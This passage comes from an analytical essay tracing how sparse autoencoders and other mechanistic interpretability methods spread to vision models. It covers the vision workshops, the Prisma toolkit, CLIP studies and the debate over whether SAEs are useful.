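| Object detection or segmentation model | 0 | 2 |
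| Human visual cortex | 1 | 0 |
| Not clear from the title | 1 | 2 |

Sorting the same papers by method gives:

| Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 1 |
| Removing part of the model or its information | 1 | 1 |
| Reading predictions or effects layer by layer | 1 | 1 |
| Generating or optimising images | 2 | 1 |
| Explaining single predictions | 0 | 3 |
| Other, or not clear from the title | 5 | 4 |

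Judging by their titles, more 2025 papers were about convolutional networks than vision transformers. But titles are only a rough guide to methods, and with 11 papers a year, a difference of one or two means little. In one of the 2025 papers, Matthew Bozoukov used a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, to study InceptionV1, the convolutional classifier from the Circuits project.

Six of the 25 papers accepted at the 2025 workshop name SAEs in their titles, but only two of these appeared in the proceedings. The others included the study of steering CLIP by Joseph and colleagues and several papers on image-generation models.

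Viacheslav Surkov presented one of the papers on image generation. Manifund's *Enabling a student to present his mechanistic interpretability work at NeurIPS* reports that ICLR, CVPR and ICML all rejected the first versions of a related paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The workshop offered research like this an audience that did not depend on the main conferences' decisions.

### From "mechanistic" to "how do vision models work?"

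The 2026 CVPR workshop, *How Do Vision Models Work?* (HOW), took place in Denver on 4 June. It lists Rott Shaham and Dravid, both from the 2025 team, as organisers. On its website, they described it as a follow-up that expanded the subject from mechanistic analysis to a "broader scientific study" of vision models that was to include observation and theory as well as experiments.

Although the name changed, the HOW workshop's call for papers kept all ten topics from 2025 and added two. One was how models generalise, including why diffusion models can produce new images instead of copying their training data. The other was what researchers can learn about the human brain from vision models. The first workshop had already included a paper on the visual cortex and a speaker, Michal Irani, who worked on links between vision models and brain activity.

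The new name made the workshop more open to people who didn't think of their work as mechanistic. The 2026 proceedings included three papers on explaining single predictions, by attribution (marking which parts of an image mattered) or by counterfactuals (changing the image to see what would alter the prediction). Both are long-standing subjects in explainable AI, but the 2025 proceedings had no papers on either.

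One of the more recognisably mechanistic papers, by Felipe Parodi and colleagues, questioned a common method for studying registers, which are blank extra tokens added to a vision transformer. Researchers set the registers' values to zero to test whether the model needs the information in them. According to the paper's title, this "overstates" how much DINO models depend on that content. Zero may be a value that never occurs in normal use, so some of the drop in performance can come from the unusual input rather than the missing information.

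In its 2026 programme, CVPR grouped the workshop with an older one under "Explainable computer vision" rather than treating it as part of a separate field. The 2025 organisers had distinguished their workshop from that older one.

### The explainability workshops adopt the methods

That older workshop is XAI4CV (Explainable AI for Computer Vision), which reached its fifth edition in 2026. CVF's *The 4th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2025) listed 12 papers on subjects such as heatmaps, concept-based classifiers and medical images. None had SAEs, transcoders, steering, circuits or the word "mechanistic" in its title.

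CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026) lists 14 proceedings papers, four of which were on mechanistic interpretability. Two used transcoders, one was about activation steering, and one was a "mechanistic analysis" of methods that protect images from being used to train diffusion models.

The workshop also taught the methods. *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop at CVPR 2026* describes a half-hour tutorial by Maximilian Dreyer of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. Dreyer planned to train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's output, search the autoencoder's features with text, and calculate which of them influenced a prediction. Participants would then look for biases, such as an association between "nurse" and gender, and suppress or strengthen the relevant features. The last part would repeat the process on the vision-language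 model Qwen3-VL.

The workshop's call for papers listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics and defined it partly as reverse-engineering a network's behaviour. This made it hard to maintain the distinction that the 2025 organisers had drawn between the two fields a year earlier.

Another series, eXCV (Explainable Computer Vision), began at the European conference ECCV in 2024 and continued at ICCV in 2025. The eXCV Workshop listed 32 papers for 2025, three of which had circuits, SAEs or mechanistic interpretability in their titles. One of those three was among the five papers in CVF's *Explainable Computer Vision* (2025). The third edition took place in Malmö in September 2026.

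The same search of titles can be applied to all the workshops. The table counts papers whose titles mention SAEs, transcoders, steering, circuits or the word "mechanistic":

| Workshop | Proceedings papers | All listed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision, June 2025 | 4 of 11 | 9 of 25 |
| XAI4CV, June 2025 | 0 of 12 | No full list |
| eXCV, October 2025 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 32 |
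| XAI4CV, June 2026 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 29 |
| How Do Vision Models Work?, June 2026 | 1 of 11 | 4 of 23 |

By 2026 the share was about 17% at both CVPR workshops. The count misses papers that use these methods without naming them in the title, such as *Line of Sight*, which uses SAEs and was one of the talks in 2025. But this affects every row, so the table is still useful for comparing the workshops.

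Four of the 23 papers at How Do Vision Models Work? were also on the programme of XAI4CV, a workshop held in the same building the day before. A separate tutorial, held in the afternoon between the two workshops, covered mechanistic methods and models designed to be interpretable. Its organisers wanted to give a unified overview of a field they considered fragmented, according to UCSD's *CVPR Tutorial*.

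### The larger meetings on mechanistic interpretability

Vision researchers could also attend the general workshops on mechanistic interpretability at machine learning conferences. The first, at ICML in 2024, received more than 140 submissions, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

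Neither figure separates vision from language, so the share of vision work is unknown. The organisers of the CVPR workshop thought the general meetings were mostly, though not entirely, about language models. Balasubramanian and colleagues had presented their method for labelling the parts of vision models at the 2024 meeting.

Vision researchers looking for people who knew about SAEs could have gone to a general interpretability workshop. The CVPR workshops were more useful for reaching vision researchers who were already at CVPR but would not have gone to a general one.

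### New people or a new name?

The 2025 workshop brought the two communities together. Six of its 25 papers had Joseph, Nanda or Arthur Conmy as a co-author. Conmy, whom Joseph had thanked in 2024 as part of the MATS community, worked on *Line of Sight* with researchers including Sarah Schwettmann, who had developed ways to test interpretability methods for vision. Joseph and Nanda co-wrote another paper, about how multimodal models retrieve facts, with researchers including Philip Torr and Ashkan Khakzar, two of the workshop's organisers from Oxford.

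But these people must have started working together before the workshop, since they presented finished papers there. Joseph and Gandelsman had also been in touch since at least 2024. The workshop made their collaborations visible to a larger audience.

Any new collaborations from the first workshop might appear among the 2026 papers, but no two people from different 2025 papers wrote one together for the second. Only five of the roughly 90 people who co-wrote the 2025 papers were authors again in 2026: Bau, Gandikota, Akshay Kulkarni, Tsui-Wei Weng and Jonas Fischer. Bau and Gandikota had already written a paper together for the first workshop, as had Kulkarni and Weng.

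This test is limited because many people attend without presenting a paper, new projects can take more than a year, and their authors may publish elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the workshops had not yet produced a group of authors who returned every year.

By 2026, the programme had moved closer to explainable AI. Joseph, Nanda and Conmy were not on that year's list of authors. The list still included AI safety researchers such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who co-wrote a mechanistic study of vision transformers trained to resist attacks.

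The explainability workshops had a more stable group of people, some of whom also took part in the new mechanistic interpretability workshops. ECCV lists nine organisers for the 2026 edition of eXCV. Three of them, Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth, had presented a paper at the first CVPR workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and three others, Amin Parchami-Araghi, Sukrut Rao and Bernt Schiele, had one at the second. Rao also helped organise XAI4CV in 2026 with Dahye Kim, who had given a talk at the first mechanistic interpretability workshop.

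Rao had also led the Max Planck group that trained some of the first SAEs for CLIP in 2024. That group had a background in explainable AI and discovered the method without Prisma or a workshop.

The vision interpretability community consisted mostly of existing research groups and a smaller number of people from AI safety. The term "mechanistic interpretability" was new at vision conferences in 2025, and organisers dropped it from their workshop's title in 2026. Researchers kept using the methods, and by then they were also presenting them at workshops that had never used the term.

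## Did the available tools decide what was studied?

Several groups had trained sparse autoencoders on vision models before anyone released a shared suite, so tools made for vision models did not start the new wave of research. Results and tools from language research had more influence, because they gave vision researchers a method, and in some cases the code, when suitable image models were already free to download.

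### What Prisma's claim predicts

Joseph and colleagues write in the Prisma paper that vision interpretability lagged behind language interpretability "partially" because researchers had limited access to tools, trained weights and standard code. In the abstract, they omit "partially" and write that the shortage hindered progress.

If the shortage of tools was an important cause, research should have picked up after the tools appeared. The new studies should use those tools, and researchers should choose models the tools support over similar models the tools don't support.

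The timing only loosely fits the idea that tools decided what was studied. Prisma launched in March 2024 and Fry posted the first SAE for a vision transformer in April, but Prisma offered no trained SAEs until 2025, so the four 2024 projects did without them. Two of Prisma's developers gave Fry feedback, but Rao and colleagues worked independently. Both projects started from Anthropic's 2023 paper on language SAEs, so that paper is more likely than Prisma to be their common cause.

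The evidence on reuse is also weak, since only one group in the sample of six recent papers loaded SAEs that another team had published. In a larger study outside that sample, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained their own SAEs for every layer of an ordinary image classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. They tried a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels because researchers had not agreed on good values for vision transformers. Prisma's suite covered only one of the three model families they studied.

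The choice of models allows a better test. Prisma's CLIP SAEs fit ViT-B/32 but not ViT-B/16, although OpenAI released both models and they differ mainly in patch size. If the available SAEs had attracted researchers, ViT-B/32 should have been more popular. In the sample of six papers, two used only ViT-B/16 and none used only ViT-B/32. The sample is very small, and ViT-B/16 has other advantages, such as higher accuracy, but these papers show no preference for the model with the larger suite of SAEs.

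The result is similar for video. Prisma can load two kinds of video transformer, but apart from the Prisma paper itself, no title at the 2025 CVPR workshop or in CVF's list for 2026 mentions video. Joseph and colleagues had blamed the scarcity of video research on both high computing costs and missing tools, and Prisma could fix only the lack of tools.

Published papers probably understate the effect of a toolkit. They leave out any student who gave up on a vision transformer in 2023 because the code was too hard to adapt, and any who learned the methods from Prisma's tutorials and then changed subject. A survey of newcomers could find such people.

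### Other explanations

Several other changes could account for the new research, and some explain its timing better than others:

| Possible cause | When it began | What it can explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs succeed on language models | Late 2023 | The timing and the choice of method | The preference for CLIP |
| Vision and language models share the transformer design | 2020 | Why methods and code carried over | Why the SAE work began only in 2024 |
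| CLIP and DINO weights are open | 2021 | The choice of models | The timing |
| Commercial models handle images and video | 2023 to 2024 | New interest from safety researchers | Work by groups with other motives |
| SAEs are cheap to train | Late 2023 | Why so many groups trained their own | Why they wanted SAEs at all |

The best evidence that available tools influenced what was studied concerns language SAEs, because some of the copying is documented. Fry adapted Joseph Bloom's language-model code for vision, and Samuel Stevens built the *saev* package from a copy of Fry's. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that researchers adapted the training methods for vision SAEs from language, and suspect that this may be one reason why vision SAEs are less sparse. Kim and colleagues also describe their work as extending recent advances on language models. Researchers have since studied the transfer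 itself, as in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets and colleagues, 2026).

The argument for infrastructure is therefore partly right, because shared tools did help vision researchers, although those tools were built for language models. It is hard to say how much the code mattered compared with the published results. An SAE consists of two matrices and a short loss function, so a competent programmer could write a basic one in a day or two. Fry used a different repository from Rao and colleagues but arrived at similar methods, which suggests that neither repository was essential.

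The shared design and the open weights were more like preconditions. Without them, Fry could not have attached code written for language models to CLIP so easily. But both had existed for years, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. Vilas and colleagues had used the logit lens on vision transformers in 2023, before SAEs became popular.

Commercial models had a clearer influence on some researchers than on others. When launching Prisma, Joseph cited them as a reason to study vision. Rao and colleagues wanted to improve concept bottleneck models, a goal that did not depend on commercial products.

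The low cost of training weakens one part of Prisma's claim. If training an SAE for a Base-sized model costs only a few dollars in compute, a lack of shared weights cannot have held back an experienced group for long. The lack of code and know-how may have been a bigger obstacle, especially for beginners.

### Why so much work on CLIP?

All four 2024 projects studied CLIP, and all six papers in the later sample used CLIP or similar image-text models. The later sample overstates the pattern, because several of its papers were found through their citations of work on steering CLIP. The 2024 projects are better evidence, and they came before the shared suites.

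Prisma's developers also followed existing habits in their choice of token and training images. Of the four projects, only Lim and colleagues' included individual patches, and all except Rao and colleagues' used ImageNet for at least one SAE.

Those habits had practical reasons. CLIP has a text encoder that can help name features, and *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP as the default image encoder in language models that accept pictures. ImageNet has labels, so researchers can quickly check whether an SAE damages classification. Using only the CLS token gives one vector per image instead of 50, which makes the training data much smaller.

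A shared suite can still make it harder for researchers to change which models they study. Wang and colleagues copied the model, layer and training images that Lim and colleagues had chosen for PatchSAE. Qin and colleagues used Prisma's published weights as their main comparison. Anyone who wants to compare a new method with these results has a reason to use the same models, even if a different encoder would suit the question better.

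Results on CLIP may not apply to other encoders, as Gohil and colleagues found when they compared five. They had to train their own SAEs for the comparison, and Kim and colleagues also trained their own for three encoders. The shared suites did not stop either group from studying a wider range of encoders.

### Did sparse autoencoders crowd out circuits?

A researcher with a large dictionary of features may catalogue them without ever working out how the model computes anything. The Circuits project aimed to explain the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. Kim and colleagues show that cataloguing features and explaining the model's computation can support each other.

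They labelled 6,600 features by hand and then linked features in neighbouring layers. They estimated each link's importance by using attribution patching to predict how much the output would change if the earlier feature took its typical value. They then worked backwards from the class score and kept the most important features at each layer, which produced a small circuit for one image and one class.

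In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers mainly detect green. Features for round shapes appear next, then features for round fruit, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. Another circuit combines detectors for contrast, lines and simple curves into a more complex curve detector, much as the Circuits researchers had found in InceptionV1.

Kim and colleagues measured how well a circuit C reproduces the full model G:

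faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score for the class, and ∅ is the model with every feature set to its typical value. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. These are the averages over 1,500 ImageNet photographs and a range of circuit sizes:

| Circuit made of | Ordinary classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
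| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The advantage over neurons is large, particularly for CLIP. But the circuits can also include an "error" node, which holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so some of the score may come from information that nobody has interpreted.

The method also simplifies the circuits by averaging each feature over all the patches and leaving out the details of attention. It can show that green features contribute to the apple feature, but not which attention head moved the information between patches. SAEs may therefore have led some researchers to study circuits of features rather than circuits of heads.

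Researchers still studied heads and layers. Liu, Ye and colleagues ranked the heads that read text in images, and Liu, Zhong and colleagues traced false reports of objects without using SAEs. Only one of the 11 titles in CVF's list for the 2026 workshop on how vision models work mentions SAEs. Others concern how vision transformers group visible parts into one object, or how predictions that change from layer to layer can reveal an error. In June 2026, *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues) introduced another SAE toolbox for vision transformers, this time with circuits of concepts as a central part.

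Circuit analysis continued, and some of it now uses SAEs, but we can't tell from this evidence what researchers would have studied if SAEs had never become popular.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The next method to move from language to vision was the cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP layer, while features in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of the MLP at their own layer and at every later one. Anthropic used this design in 2025 to trace how language models reach their answers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied it to CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, inspired by its use in language. CVF lists the paper in the proceedings of the 2026 XAI4CV workshop.

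The predicted output of MLP layer j is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = z₁W₁,ⱼ + z₂W₂,ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼ,ⱼ

The vector zᵢ lists the active features at layer i, and the matrix Wᵢ,ⱼ converts them into a contribution to layer j. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can see how much layer 3 contributed to the output of layer 9.

A model with 12 layers needs 78 of these matrices, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders. Chatzoudis and colleagues used 12,288 features per layer, for a total of about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the vision transformer itself has. Shared weights would therefore save much more work here than for ordinary SAEs.

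The researchers tested the method by replacing all 12 MLP outputs in ViT-B/32 with the predicted ones and measuring classification accuracy:

| Images and replaced tokens | Original model | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLS only | 61.65% | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| CIFAR-100, all tokens | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| ImageNet-100, CLS only | 80.42% | 80.46% | 80.86% |
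| ImageNet-100, all tokens | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Replacing the MLP outputs with transcoder outputs for the CLS token alone hardly affects accuracy, but this is an easy test because the original MLPs still process the other 49 tokens. When the transcoders handle every token, their errors build up from layer to layer and accuracy falls by about 8 to 12 percentage points. A researcher who studied only the CLS token would have concluded that the replacement works almost perfectly, so the common focus on that token can change a study's conclusions.

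The newer design also did slightly worse than ordinary transcoders when it replaced every token, but it has the advantage of providing information about earlier layers. For each image, Chatzoudis and colleagues ranked the layers by their contribution to the last MLP output. Removing the top contributor lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four left accuracy unchanged at about 80.6%. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, removing the top contributor lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the ranking is less informative there.

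Fry's SAE for vision appeared about seven months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. Cross-layer transcoders took about a year to reach vision models, even though Prisma already supported related designs. There is no sign here that shared vision tools sped up the transfer of methods, but two cases cannot establish a trend, and the transcoder network, with 850 million weights, was harder to train.

### Building on a disputed method

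While vision researchers were adopting SAEs, some language researchers were losing confidence in them. Google DeepMind had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, but in March 2025, shortly before the Prisma paper came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the company's interpretability team would give basic SAE research a lower priority.

The team had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, comparing them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal values. Both methods learned from one set of requests and were then tested on new ones, disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. The linear probes were almost perfect. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new requests.

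Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original values, so the SAE had lost information that the task needed. Training it further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they expected the method to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Their own SAEs had revealed accidental formatting differences between the datasets.

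Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and made them harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Neel Nanda, who had guided Prisma's early development, co-authored both this study and the DeepMind announcement.

For the first two kinds of difficulty, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on the test data. They asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test result. An extra option can make that result worse, because the practitioner may pick an SAE that was merely lucky on the validation data. On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113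 tasks, and the average result fell slightly.

The follow-up post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs often looked promising at first, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare them with.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to the aims of mechanistic interpretability. The task is to find where a language model stores a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers use a method to choose features, then replace their values with those from a run on a different question. If the features represent the concept, the model's answer should change accordingly. A method trained with labelled examples did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that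 entrants in a later competition made further progress on this task with non-linear methods.

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from known features. They found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### The defence of sparse autoencoders

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusions drawn from the classification tests. Marks argued that even an SAE that split every vector perfectly into meaningful concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect. Another commenter on the DeepMind post added that a reconstruction with any error contains less information than the original, so the SAE starts at a disadvantage.

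A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and on known faults in SAEs. The size of the gap also mattered, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should at least have come close.

Marks considered a different use more promising. If a model relies on a misleading cue, and nobody has examples that separate the cue from the correct answer, a person could look through the model's features, recognise the cue and remove it. Marks had helped develop such a method for language models, but conceded that deleting certain words had also worked well on the task used to test the method.

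Marks agreed that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts should lower their expectations. The blogger agarriga is more optimistic. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga thinks that SAEs "kind of work now" and could become much better, but admits that they hadn't helped in agarriga's own research. The argument extends to steering, where the Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper in which simple methods steered language models better than SAEs, and a reply reporting that SAEs can do better.

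All of the negative tests described here used language models or artificial data, so they do not settle whether SAEs are useful for vision. Kim and colleagues tested the use that Marks had in mind. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the classifier had learned to treat graffiti as evidence for a freight car. The researchers identified the graffiti feature from the circuit for a single image and removed it. They did the same for six other classes with known misleading cues.

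They then measured how well the model separated real members of each class from images that contained only the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 85%. An existing method scored slightly higher, at 0.917, but it analyses all the training images of a class, whereas the SAE method needed only one image per class to find the cue. This result supports Marks's argument better than another comparison of classification performance would, although the test covered only seven classes.

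This dispute matters less for Prisma as a whole than for its SAEs, because HookedViT, activation patching and the logit lens would remain useful even if researchers stopped training SAEs.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

Qin and colleagues responded to the weaknesses of SAEs by building sparsity into CLIP itself. The team included Sonia Joseph, so one of Prisma's developers was already working on an alternative to SAEs. They changed the usual training by adding a ReLU after the final matrix, which turns negative outputs into zeros, and by widening the output from 768 numbers to 55,296.

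This produces sparse vectors because CLIP's training pushes the vectors of a picture and a wrong caption apart, and when no number is negative, their similarity can reach zero only if the two share no active features. In ordinary CLIP, the similarity can also reach zero when positive and negative products cancel. With tens of thousands of features available, the model can give different subjects different features.

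Qin and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs and compared it with an ordinary CLIP model:

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Features active | 100% | 0.66% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

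Classification is about as good as before, but matching images with captions is worse. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the sparse model concentrates on the main subject, while captions often mention several things.

For comparison, the Sparse CLIP researchers put the reconstruction from one of Prisma's SAEs into a smaller CLIP model. Average accuracy on the same six tests fell from 57.5% to 56.6%. Sparse CLIP also scored higher on a measure of similarity among the images that activate a feature, at 0.549 against 0.519 for the Prisma SAE. The two methods used different base models and training images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of building in sparsity.

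Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and words, which makes them easier to name. Copies of the model saved during training also show how a feature can change. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

Sparse CLIP cannot replace SAEs for every purpose, because explaining its features does not explain the ordinary CLIP models people already use. Sparse CLIP also requires training a new model on billions of image-text pairs, while a student can train an SAE for an existing model in an afternoon. Few university groups could repeat the full experiment, so research on Sparse CLIP depends more on companies releasing weights than SAE research does.

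### What happened in other fields

Researchers in other fields have measured the effect of shared resources more directly. The main difficulty is selection. If materials in a well-run collection lead to more research, the collection may have helped, or its managers may have picked the most important materials.

Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying biological resource centres, which store and distribute cell lines and microorganisms. Some smaller collections had moved to a major centre for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. They compared citations to 108 articles about the transferred materials with citations to 108 similar articles, before and after the moves.

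Suppose yearly citations to the first group rise from 10 to 18, while those to the second fall from 10 to 9. The first group now gets 1.8 times as many citations as before and the second 0.9 times as many, so the move appears to have doubled citations. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that the actual increase was between 57% and 135%. It was larger for articles in lesser-known journals.

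The centres certify cell lines by testing whether each one matches its label. SAEs have no real equivalent of this service, because model-sharing sites store weights but don't routinely check that an SAE behaves as its developers reported. The impossible L0 in Prisma's comparison with Daujotas's SAE shows how useful such a check could be. Sharing SAEs should still have a smaller effect than sharing cell lines, because a group can retrain a small SAE in an hour or two, while a lost cell line may be irreplaceable.

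Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, asked whether easier access also changes what people study. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that removed costly restrictions on two types of genetically engineered mice. The researchers compared these with mice made using other techniques. The final study covered 2,171 mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

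Cheaper access to the mice brought in new researchers and new topics. Citations to articles about these mice increased, and most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not used them before. The citing papers also contained more keywords not previously linked to each mouse.

The closest parallel in vision is probably OpenAI's 2021 release of CLIP's weights, which gave outsiders access to a model that few of them could have trained. Prisma lowered a smaller barrier, the effort of adapting code. It may have brought in newcomers too, but nobody has compared who studied supported and unsupported models before and after its release.

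Shared resources can also narrow a field. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues tracked which datasets machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Within many research areas, work became concentrated on fewer datasets, and a small number of institutions had created many of the most popular ones. The study had no comparison group, so it can't isolate the cause of this concentration.

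The difference may lie in how people use a resource. A mouse is a research material that each laboratory can use to ask its own question, while a benchmark is useful because everyone reports results on the same data. HookedViT is more like the mouse. A published SAE becomes more like a benchmark when others use it as the standard comparison, as Qin and colleagues did with Prisma's.

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura proposed that a method spreads as part of a "standardized package", a theory combined with standard techniques that many laboratories can apply to their own problems. In cancer research, the package combined the theory that certain genes cause cancer with new methods for manipulating DNA.

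Superposition provided the theory, SAEs provided the technique, and open models gave each group something to apply it to. Rao and colleagues used this combination for concept bottleneck models, while Daujotas used it to edit pictures. The combination explains why groups with different aims adopted SAEs at about the same time, even if they didn't share a vision library.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) fits less well. Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Vision transformers did have an advantage over older convolutional networks, because researchers could reuse software written for language models. But Matthew Bozoukov still trained SAEs on InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Linear probes, which beat SAEs in several of the language tests, are also simpler, need less compute and run on the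 same hardware, so a hardware advantage cannot explain why SAEs attracted so much attention.
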